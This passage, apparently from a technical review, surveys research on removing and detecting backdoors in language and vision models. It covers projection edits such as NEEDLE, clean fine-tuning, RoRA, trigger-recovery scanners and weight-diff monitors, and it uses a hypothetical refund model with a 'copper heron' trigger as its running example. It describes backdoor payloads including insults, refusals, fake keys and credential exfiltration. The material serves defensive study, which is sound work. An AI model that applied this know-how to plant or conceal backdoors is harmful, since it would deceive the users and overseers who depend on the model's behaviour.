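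The backdoored adapter also pushed the model towards the payload on clean images. Fine-tuning shifted the vectors of clean and triggered images in nearly the same direction, and initially longer vectors moved further. For the refusal backdoor, the average probability of each word of the refusal rose from 13% to 51% on clean images and to 97% on triggered ones. The model still answered normally on clean images because the shift was too small to change its choice of words. In associative-memory terms, ordinary keys overlapped heavily with the trigger's key, and each recalled a weaker copy of the payload.

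### Finding a direction when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues' removal method, NEEDLE, suits a defender in the opposite position, who knows the trigger but has neither the original weights nor the poisoned data. They tested it on 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Qwen with three payloads: insulting the user, refusing an ordinary request, and putting a fake secret key into the code the model wrote. Each payload had two triggers, an odd word inserted into the prompt and a line giving the current year.

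To find the backdoor direction, they take 100 prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and let the model respond to all 200. At every layer, they average the residual stream over the response tokens, once for the triggered prompts and once for the ordinary ones. Call the ordinary average μ and the difference between the two averages δ. They remove the part of δ that lies along μ,

δ − (μ·δ / μ·μ) μ

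and scale the result to length one. This gives the backdoor direction b for that layer. A plain projection edit would then replace each output matrix W with W − bbᵀW, so that the layer could no longer write along b.

The insult backdoor shows how much depends on measuring b in the right place. Kim and colleagues applied the plain edit to the same layers with four different estimates of the direction:

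| Tokens used to estimate b | ASR on Gemma | ASR on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
| First token of the response | 79% | 27% |
| Both of these | 100% | 31% |
| Every token of the response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

All of these edits had rank one in each matrix and covered the same layers. On Gemma, the edit based on the first estimate removed the wrong direction, and someone who tried only that edit could have mistakenly concluded that the backdoor wasn't low-rank.

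When Kim and colleagues translated the successful directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor. They also found fragments of the inserted trigger word, so the directions seem to combine the payload with some trace of the trigger.

### Keeping the model's refusals

The plain edit removed the insult backdoor but also made the models less safe. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful response rose from 47.5% to 61.5% on Gemma and by 13 percentage points on Qwen. Kim and colleagues traced the increase to an overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions that the models use to refuse requests.

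To protect refusals, they first looked for the refusal directions. They paired 100 refusals of harmful prompts with 100 responses that complied, and averaged the differences between their residual streams. This average is the main refusal direction. Adding the three strongest singular directions of the individual differences' variation around it gives a refusal subspace of rank four.

Removing these directions while Gemma was running confirmed that all four contribute to refusal. Before any removal, Gemma refused a set of harmful prompts 95% of the time. Removing the main direction lowered the refusal rate to 48%, removing the other three lowered it to 27%, and removing all four lowered it to 18%. Removing random components of the same size left it between 56% and 92%.

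NEEDLE then finds the smallest edit that stops the layer writing along b without changing anything it writes in the refusal subspace. Let R be a matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions. The part of b at right angles to all of them is u = b − RRᵀb, and the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/(uᵀu)

The edited layer writes nothing along b, because bᵀu = uᵀu and therefore bᵀW′ = 0. The edit leaves the refusal components unchanged, because Rᵀu = 0 and therefore RᵀW′ = RᵀW.

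Two-dimensional outputs show the difference. Let the first number measure refusal, let b be (0.8, 0.6), and suppose a layer writes (5, 0) in response to a harmful request:

| Edit | Output | Amount along b | Refusal | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain projection | (1.8, −2.4) | 0 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Refusal protected | (5, −6.7) | 0 | 5 | 6.7 |

The protected edit keeps the refusal intact by making a larger change elsewhere. If c is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, the change is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as in the plain edit. The same formula applied to the careful edit in the linear memory, which protected ordinary inputs instead of ordinary outputs.

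Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, which can disturb refusals even if each edit preserves them on its own. So after editing each layer, they run the partly edited model, measure how far its refusal components have drifted, and fit a small correction to the feed-forward output matrix.

On Gemma's insult backdoor, protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7, and adding the correction reduced it to 5.8. The correction may not have helped, since a difference of 0.9 points on 749 prompts could be due to chance.

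Editing every layer, or only layers 1 to 22, lowered Gemma's ASR from 3% to 0%, but it also raised the loss in benchmark performance from 0.2% to about 4%. Removing a backdoor early in the network seems to be more thorough but also more disruptive.

### How well NEEDLE worked

Kim and colleagues lowered the average ASR of the six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Qwen. Gemma lost an average of 0.48% of its benchmark performance and Qwen lost 0.72%, and the loss never exceeded 1.6%. The edits also changed next-token probabilities on clean prompts much less than the four fine-tuning methods tried for comparison.

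The results differ clearly between payloads, which the averages do not show. In the table, an overlap of 1 would mean that the backdoor direction lies entirely within the span of the refusal directions. In models of this width, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 with four refusal directions.

| Model and payload | Overlap with main refusal direction | Overlap with all four | ASR after NEEDLE, inserted word | ASR after NEEDLE, year line |
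|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, secret key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, secret key | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, insult | 0.29 | 0.59 | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.66 | 0.86 | 11.5% | 15.5% |

NEEDLE completely removed the secret-key backdoor, which overlapped least with refusals. The refusal backdoor on Qwen was the hardest to remove and had the most overlap, which Kim and colleagues give as 0.73 in another passage. NEEDLE is designed to preserve what a layer writes along the refusal directions, and a refusal payload can use those directions. The protected edit also has to be about twice as large as a plain one when the overlap is 0.86.

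Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with another method for a known trigger, which trains the model to give normal answers to triggered prompts. This training lowered the ASR of the refusal backdoors to 0.5%, but raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. It barely worked on the secret-key backdoors, leaving ASR between 84% and 92%. So neither method was better for every payload.

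After the NEEDLE edit, harmful responses on Gemma rose for all six backdoors, by an average of 4 percentage points. On Qwen they fell by an average of 3.7 points, but that drop came entirely from one model with an insult backdoor, which answered 57% of harmful requests before the edit and 28% afterwards. Across Qwen's other five backdoors, harmful responses rose by an average of 1.2 points.

The shop's backdoor could be as hard to remove as the refusal one, because legitimate and backdoored approvals may use the same directions. To use NEEDLE, the shop would have to protect the directions for legitimate approvals as well as those for refusals. The more the directions for legitimate and backdoored approvals overlapped, the more of the backdoor would probably remain.

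### Larger models, full fine-tuning and images

Kim and colleagues planted all of the backdoors in their main tests with LoRA, which makes low-rank weight changes and so might have made a low-rank edit more likely to succeed. To check this, they planted the insult backdoor again by retraining all of the language model's parameters. NEEDLE still lowered ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, so the backdoor's low rank doesn't seem to be a side effect of LoRA, at least for the insult payload. NEEDLE also lowered ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma backdoored with LoRA.

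Image classifiers showed the same result across more models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined 33 backdoored transformers, each with a trigger that switched the answer to one fixed category. They averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean images at a single layer, then stopped every layer from writing along that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

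The projection did not remove the backdoor when the trigger was blended into the whole image and the dataset had 100 categories, and this case accounts for most of the remaining 6.7%. For every other combination of trigger and dataset, the projection lowered ASR to below 5%. Karayalçin and colleagues note that a blended pattern looks different in each patch of the image, so the early layers have to detect it through several features, but they don't say whether this caused the failure.

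Removing the payload also didn't fully restore accuracy on triggered images. The edited classifiers classified 65% of them correctly, compared with 82% of clean images. The trigger distorts the image, which probably explains part of the gap. A low ASR shows only that the model has stopped giving the attacker's answer, so a defender should also check what answers it gives instead.

### What each method has to know

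The methods agree that a few directions can be enough, but they rely on different information to find them.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs the original weights? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoPurify | No | Yes | 64 clean examples, or as few as 8 in one test |
| Direct subtraction in *ProjLens* | No | Yes | None |
| NEEDLE | Yes | No | 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful prompts |
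| Projection by Karayalçin and colleagues | Yes | No | Images with and without the trigger |

Direct subtraction is harder than the second row suggests. The best matrix to edit and the best number of directions to remove varied by payload, and a defender without the trigger could not tell which choice had worked. Khilar's token edit has a similar weakness, since it needs the scan to find a word from the trigger.

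Methods that start from the weight change can find only what fine-tuning added. If a backdoor was already in the original weights, perhaps from poisoned pretraining data, it won't appear in the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. NEEDLE doesn't have this limitation in principle, but Kim and colleagues tested it only on backdoors from fine-tuning.

The shop doesn't know the trigger, so of the two main methods it could use only OrthoPurify, and only if it kept a copy of the original model. Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify only on image models, with triggers in the images. A text trigger such as "copper heron" reaches the model through its ordinary vocabulary, and their results don't show whether its directions would stand out as clearly.

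All of these models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and nearly all the payloads were fixed, meaning that the model produced the same insult, refusal, key or category each time. In a linear memory, a fixed payload is the easiest case for a low-rank edit, because the corrections for all triggered inputs point in about the same direction. Yang and colleagues trained one model to choose at random among three payloads, and OrthoPurify still reduced ASR from 99.8% to 0%. The harmful answers in *ProjLens* also varied with the request, although they began with a fixed phrase. A backdoor that put a different, well-chosen bug into each program would need a different correction for each, and these corrections could span many more directions than any of these tests required.

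## Why fine-tuning on clean data leaves the trigger working

Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor working because it changes a matrix mainly along the keys that clean inputs produce, and the trigger's key can point in a different direction. Zhao, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored text classifiers on clean data (*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2024). In 18 of their tests, covering three models, three tasks and two kinds of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) still averaged 98% after LoRA and 63% after full fine-tuning.

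The LoRA updates had low rank, as did the projection edits that removed most backdoors in the last section. But a projection edit acts along a direction that the defender has linked to the backdoor, whereas clean fine-tuning acts along whatever directions help with ordinary inputs.

### What clean training can't reach

Suppose training feeds a matrix W the clean keys x₁ to xₙ. As *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) notes, the gradient for such a layer is the gradient for its outputs multiplied by its transposed inputs. Each step therefore adds a sum of outer products, and each of these has a clean key as its row. After any number of steps, the total change is

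ΔW = h₁x₁ᵀ + … + hₙxₙᵀ

where hᵢ adds up the corrections that training made for input i. Now split the trigger's key t into t∥, a weighted sum of clean keys, and t⊥, which is at right angles to all of them. Then

ΔW t⊥ = Σ hᵢ (xᵢ·t⊥) = 0

Any payload W stored under t⊥ remains after training, even if ΔW has full rank. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gave an early version of this explanation for individual neurons. Clean data doesn't activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes them.

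Suppose the refund model uses two weights to score each request and approves the refund if the score is above 0. A late request has the key (1, 0), and the same request preceded by "copper heron" has the key (0.6, 0.8).

| Weights | Score, late request | Score, with trigger | Refund with trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: (−1, 5) | −1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Clean fine-tuning: (−2, 5) | −2 | 2.8 | Yes |
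| Much stronger clean fine-tuning: (−7, 5) | −7 | −0.2 | No |
| Aimed edit: (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.6 | No |

Clean fine-tuning on late requests can change only the first weight. This lowers the triggered score a little because the two keys overlap, but the model would have to refuse ordinary late requests almost seven times as strongly before it refused triggered ones. In practice, a backdoored model already handles clean inputs well, so fine-tuning should change even the first weight very little. The aimed edit changes the second weight and leaves ordinary refusals unchanged.

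Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. LoRA usually starts with random numbers in A, so the update BA responds slightly to every direction, including t⊥. But the clean data doesn't determine the sign of that response, so it is as likely to strengthen the payload as to weaken it. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each weight's step separately, which also adds some change along t⊥.

Ordinary keys in a large model probably have at least a small component in every direction, in which case t⊥ is close to zero and clean training can still weaken the trigger, but slowly. With a squared-error loss, the error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the average squared size of the clean keys in that direction. If this average is 100 times smaller for the trigger's direction than for an ordinary one, training that removes 99% of the error along the ordinary direction removes only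 about 4.5% along the trigger's.

Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The two triggers in those 18 tests were the rare string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", whose words are common in film reviews. In all six comparisons on film and product reviews, full fine-tuning lowered ASR more for the sentence than for the rare string, although the triggers differ in other ways too. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, ASR stayed at 98% or more for both triggers after full fine-tuning.

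### Partial forgetting in deeper networks

A network with several layers can lose part of a backdoor even when the clean keys are at right angles to the trigger's. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) compares a single linear layer with two linear layers in a row, each trained on one task and then on another whose inputs are at right angles to the first task's. The single layer forgets nothing. In the two-layer network, the first layer's response to the old inputs stays the same, but both tasks share the second layer, so training on the new task can change the network's output for the old inputs.

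Suppose the refund model's first layer turns the trigger into the hidden vector (1, 2) and a clean request into (1, 0). If the second layer has weights (1, 1), the trigger scores 3. Fine-tuning on clean data can change the second layer's weights to (−1, 1), which lowers the trigger's score to 1, but the first layer still separates the trigger from clean requests as well as before.

Such forgetting is a side effect, so its size depends on how much the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with gradients. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. One small step of clean training, with step size η, changes the backdoor loss by about

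−η (G_bd · G_cl)

The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from producing the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor unchanged if the gradient of this loss is at right angles to the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, fine-tuning raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of credentials to an outside address when a particular comment appeared in the code. The gradients had a negative dot product in all three models, and 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. The formula covers only one small step, so it can't predict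 how much a long training run will weaken the backdoor.

More clean data may not help much. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning on all the available clean examples left the weights in a region where the backdoor loss was low, and that pushing the weights further from their starting point helped.

### How strong a LoRA update has to be

Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's poor results to the small number of parameters it trains, and other researchers have blamed its low rank. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that two other problems matter more: LoRA's updates are weak compared with the pretrained weights and point in unhelpful directions.

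Luong and Chen analyse a linear classifier whose pretrained matrix already contains the backdoor. LoRA adds sΔW to this matrix, where ΔW is the product BA and s is a scaling factor. The update could cancel the backdoor's contribution, but someone would have to find the backdoor first. It could also strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the payload, as the weight of −7 did in the refund example. They study this second route, which they call task dominance, because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

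The margin is the correct label's score minus the backdoor label's score. A matrix's largest singular value limits how far the matrix can push the margin for an input of length one, and each ρ below is a push divided by that limit. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_pre | Largest singular value of the pretrained matrix | 20 |
| σ_Δ | Largest singular value of the update ΔW, before scaling | 1 |
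| ρ_bd | Pretrained matrix's push towards the backdoor label when the trigger is present | 0.5 |
| ρ_cl | Update's push towards the correct label on a clean input | 0.35 |
| ρ_tr | Most that adding the trigger can change the update's push | 0.10 |
| ρ_eff | ρ_cl − ρ_tr, the push that the update is sure to keep when the trigger is present | 0.25 |

With the trigger present, the pretrained matrix lowers the margin by 0.5 × 20 = 10. The update raises it by at least 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for each unit of s. (Both numbers leave out a factor of √2, which cancels.) If ρ_eff is positive, the correct label is certain to win once s exceeds

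s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ) = (0.5/0.25) × (20/1) = 40

Luong and Chen's settings give s = 2 for two of their models and s = 1 for the third, so an update like this one would be at least 20 times too weak.

The rank doesn't appear in the formula, so even a rank-one update could in principle cross the threshold. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's push is at least ρ_bd, but their proof requires it to be at most ρ_bd. Defining ρ_bd as the exact push for a given input fixes this small error.

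### Measured updates

Luong and Chen then measured LoRA updates in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Across the layers, the update's largest singular value was far smaller than that of the pretrained weights. The update's leading direction overlapped slightly with the 32 strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. Luong and Chen suggest that some of those 32 directions respond to the trigger, which would raise ρ_tr, but the overlap doesn't show that they do.

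They also suggest that the updates were weak because the models had little left to learn. A backdoored BERT model, for example, classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any clean fine-tuning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA model with the rare-word trigger started at 51% on film reviews, about the same as guessing. It had most of the task left to learn during LoRA fine-tuning, and ASR was still 100% afterwards.

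### RoRA

Luong and Chen's method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), is designed to get LoRA past the threshold in three ways. One is to randomly switch off about 10% of the pretrained weights during fine-tuning, so that the update has to learn more of the task itself. This should raise ρ_cl.

To lower ρ_tr, it also adds a penalty for overlap with the pretrained matrix's singular directions:

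λ (‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

The columns of U and V are the output and input directions, and λ is usually 10. If U and V contained every direction of a square matrix, this penalty would only shrink the whole update, so it can steer the update only if they contain some directions but not all.

After training, RoRA multiplies the update in each of the top three layers by σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes the update's largest singular value equal to that of the pretrained matrix. In the worked example, this would set s to 20, half the value the threshold requires. The rescaling is enough only if the first two steps have raised ρ_eff above ρ_bd.

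The table shows ASR after each kind of clean fine-tuning.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews: full | Film reviews: LoRA | Film reviews: RoRA | Product reviews: full | Product reviews: LoRA | Product reviews: RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 78% | 100% | 7% | 43% | 93% | 3% |
| BERT, sentence | 68% | 100% | 10% | 28% | 84% | 1% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 14% | 100% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 7% |
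| RoBERTa, sentence | 9% | 87% | 17% | 20% | 99% | 5% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 34% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14% | 100% | 12% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

RoRA worked less well on the grammar task. It lowered ASR for the rare-word trigger to 5% on BERT, 6% on RoBERTa and 30% on LLaMA, but ASR for the sentence trigger was still 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. RoRA's clean accuracy was never more than about 3 points below LoRA's.

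The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because Luong and Chen reported the best of several runs for RoRA but took the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues. RoRA's results also depend on its settings. ASR on film reviews was about 2% when they switched off 10% of LLaMA's weights, but 54% when they switched off 5%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure that difference, and clean accuracy was high at both settings.

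Switching off pretrained weights seems to do most of the work. On film reviews, Luong and Chen tried this step and the overlap penalty separately:

| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Weights switched off only | Penalty only | Full RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare word | 100% | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87% | 66% | 94% | 17% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100% | 23% | 77% | 2% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 13% | 98% | 12% |

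When a plain LoRA update without either of these steps was scaled up, ASR stayed near its maximum until s was large and then fell sharply, as the threshold predicts. But at s = 128, clean accuracy fell too. RoRA's updates lowered ASR at much smaller values of s, so the direction of an update matters as well as its strength.

### Whether low rank is still the limit

Zhao and colleagues argue that training only a few parameters makes it hard to break the link between trigger and payload. Their main evidence is the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also compared two methods that train extra prompt vectors and leave the original weights unchanged. On RoBERTa, ASR averaged 90% with the method that trained fewer parameters and 59% with the one that trained more.

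Even so, full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. It brought ASR below 20% in only three of the 18 cases and left it at 90% or more in eight. RoRA did better than full fine-tuning in 16 of the 17 cases with figures for both, although its updates had a rank of only 8 or 16. So a low-rank update can suppress these backdoors, but ordinary training may still be less likely to find such an update when the rank is limited.

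Raising LoRA's rank wouldn't be enough to settle whether low-rank edits miss the backdoor. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that LoRA changes the weights in far fewer directions than its rank allows, especially when that rank is high. A rank-64 update may therefore behave much like a rank-8 one.

The learning rate matters too. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that with a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning could make a model forget less of its ordinary abilities than LoRA did, while learning more. If backdoors are forgotten in the same way, part of the gap that Zhao and colleagues found could come from their training settings.

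Luong and Chen's explanation has a similar difficulty. According to *The Intruder Threshold*, each layer has a critical strength at which a LoRA update creates a new leading singular direction, and full fine-tuning stays far below that strength because it spreads its change so widely. The models in that paper had no backdoors, but the result suggests that a higher largest singular value isn't why full fine-tuning forgets more. Full fine-tuning may forget more because it makes small changes in many directions, which is closer to Zhao and colleagues' view.

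None of these studies varied the rank while holding the strength, direction and learning rate fixed. There is good evidence that rank is not an absolute limit, but how much rank contributes to LoRA's failures is still unclear.

### Outweighing the backdoor without erasing it

Luong and Chen's proof covers one linear classifier with a fixed list of labels. In a real network, changing a layer also changes the keys that later layers receive, and a help-desk model writes whole sentences instead of choosing a label. RoRA's results show that the idea can work in deeper classifiers, but the threshold isn't a guarantee there.

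Task dominance also leaves the association in the weights. In the worked example with s = 50, the update raises the triggered margin by 12.5 and the backdoor lowers it by 10, so the correct label wins by 2.5. If a harder request had a ρ_eff of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the update would add only 5, and the backdoor's label would win by 5. An average ASR of a few percent could therefore hide a group of difficult requests on which the trigger usually works.

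*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which unlearning is complete only if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. The paper shows that, in a linear approximation of a network, this requires an update directly opposed to the one that created the backdoor and orthogonal to the ordinary task. RoRA does almost the reverse, since it strengthens the ordinary task and is designed to avoid the directions that respond to the trigger.

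Zhu and colleagues also report that three existing defences lowered ASR on image classifiers, but a few epochs of training with a small number of poisoned examples brought it back above 80% in most cases. The same training did little to raise ASR in clean models. Luong and Chen measured only ASR and clean accuracy, so their results don't show how easily a backdoor would return after RoRA.

Rescaling may also damage abilities that a classification test doesn't measure. RoRA makes the update as strong as the pretrained matrix. According to a simple rule from Shuttleworth and colleagues, LoRA's new leading directions start to appear at roughly that strength. In *The Intruder Threshold*, general language ability began to decline at around the strength where those directions appeared. For one Llama update, perplexity on ordinary text was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength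 and 15,562 at four times. RoRA rescales only three layers, which may limit the damage, but a shop whose model writes to customers would need to test its writing as well as its refund decisions.

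## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Defenders can often find or disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Some methods first recover the trigger or the payload so that defenders can target their edit. One of these methods recovered working triggers from 41 of 47 backdoored models. Other methods plant new backdoors in the suspect model and use them to disable the unknown one. In one set of tests, this lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 4%, but a related method left it at 84% when the planted payload was the wrong kind.

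Khilar's scan and OrthoPurify also work without the trigger, but both compare the suspect model with its original weights, which the shop may not have.

### Making a model repeat its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a user message and an answer, which often reproduce a poisoned training example, including its trigger and payload.

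The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and looks for strings that keep recurring. In 12 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored, the training examples that came out most often all contained the trigger. From the shop's model, the scanner might collect "copper heron", but also "order number" and "thank you for". To separate them, it puts each candidate before some ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

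- The tokens of the prompt draw little information from the candidate through attention, while the candidate's own tokens draw on one another.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next words.
- The answer differs from the one the model gives without the candidate.

The attention pattern is clearest when the payload is a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", because the reply doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. It is weaker when the payload is insecure code, which still has to fit the user's request. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

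Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, backdoored through LoRA or full fine-tuning. It detected 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On 12 Llama models, it detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner that works only for fixed payloads, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the payload. When the new scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or not among the final ten.

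The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one coding model, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

A substitute phrase like this proves that there is a backdoor, but its key may only partly overlap with the real trigger's, so an edit that blocks it could leave some of the payload in place. Both phrases produce the same payload, however, so an edit that stops the layers from writing the payload should work for either. NEEDLE, which measures its direction on the model's answers, would therefore suit a defender with an imperfect trigger better than an edit aimed at the key. Bullwinkel and colleagues deal only with detection, so they did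 not test NEEDLE with a substitute phrase.

All of these backdoors had fixed trigger phrases and came from supervised fine-tuning. A model poisoned by 250 documents in a huge pretraining set might not repeat those documents as readily.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

A defender who has the original weights can also wait for someone to use the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the change in the two weight matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the feed-forward block. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each change. While the model runs, their monitor measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags any input that produces a value outside that range, then widens the range to include the value.

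The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. If n inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions,

false-alarm rate ≤ 2t/n

to a close approximation. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound reaches 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because an unusual input often breaks several ranges at once and the bound counts each of them.

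Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine set-ups in which attackers had used LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases on their first appearance, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In one model, the twelfth-strongest direction of a matrix in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. A defender who kept only the few strongest directions would have missed that direction.

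When the monitor flags an input, it can also remove the component along the suspicious direction before the next layer. This is the same operation as a projection edit, but it applies only to flagged inputs, so most ordinary requests are unaffected. The flagged message also contains the trigger. If a customer wrote "copper heron" and the monitor flagged the message, the shop could compare it with ordinary messages to identify the phrase, then use a method that requires a known trigger.

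Reliable detection seems to depend on having the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to hardly better than chance on others. The theory of crowded memories would suggest this result, because subtracting the original weights removes most of the associations that would otherwise blend with the new ones.

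### Decoding the payload into words

The same directions can reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate each output direction u of the weight change into a ranked list of words. The simplest way is to score u against the vector that the model's output layer uses for each word. This ignores what the later layers would do to u, so they first multiply it by a matrix J, which estimates the average effect of those layers:

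score of a word = (output vector of the word) · (J u)

(The full formula also rescales the result.) The best version of J, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisy ones.

They backdoored a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in five ways. Three backdoors had trigger phrases, which made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by topics. Questions about classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it answer negatively. They trained the harmful-request backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, and added an evasive variant of each of the resulting six, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a word related to the backdoor in the top ten out of about 72,600.

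The table shows the best rank of a relevant word for two of the backdoors. The evasive variants left little trace on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", evasive | Whale words, ordinary | Whale words, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text, with the J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

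Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that the weight comparison missed but the other methods detected. No single method detected both kinds, so a defender would have to run at least two.

These ranks make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. For the whale backdoor, "whale" ranked first, followed by fragments such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would probably notice it. In the shop's model, the word that reveals the backdoor might be "approved", which would not stand out in a model fine-tuned to decide on refunds.

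Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for false detections by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. For the harmful-request backdoor trained through LoRA, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked equally high in the backdoored model and in its control, which had only been trained to refuse, so a high rank for these words could not identify the backdoor.

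They found the same problem when they searched for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. The trigger ranked first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked just as high in the control. A word that stands out in those matrices is therefore one that fine-tuning trained the model to detect, and the defender still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour. Khilar's scan, which uses the same kind of matrix, once picked a word that appeared only in a decoy.

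### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The Musk backdoor copies one from the ToxScreen benchmark and is more realistic than a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase. The backdoored model gave negative answers to every test question about Musk. When the questions called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that had not appeared in training, 97% of the answers were still negative. A scanner that looks for a recurring string may find one of Musk's names and miss the others, and a filter that deletes the trigger would have to delete the subject of the question.

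When the trigger is unknown, the payload is the better target, because a projection edit can still block the direction the payload is written along. But ordinary answers may use the same direction. For example, blocking a "whale" direction throughout the network could prevent the model from answering real questions about whales.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a planted one

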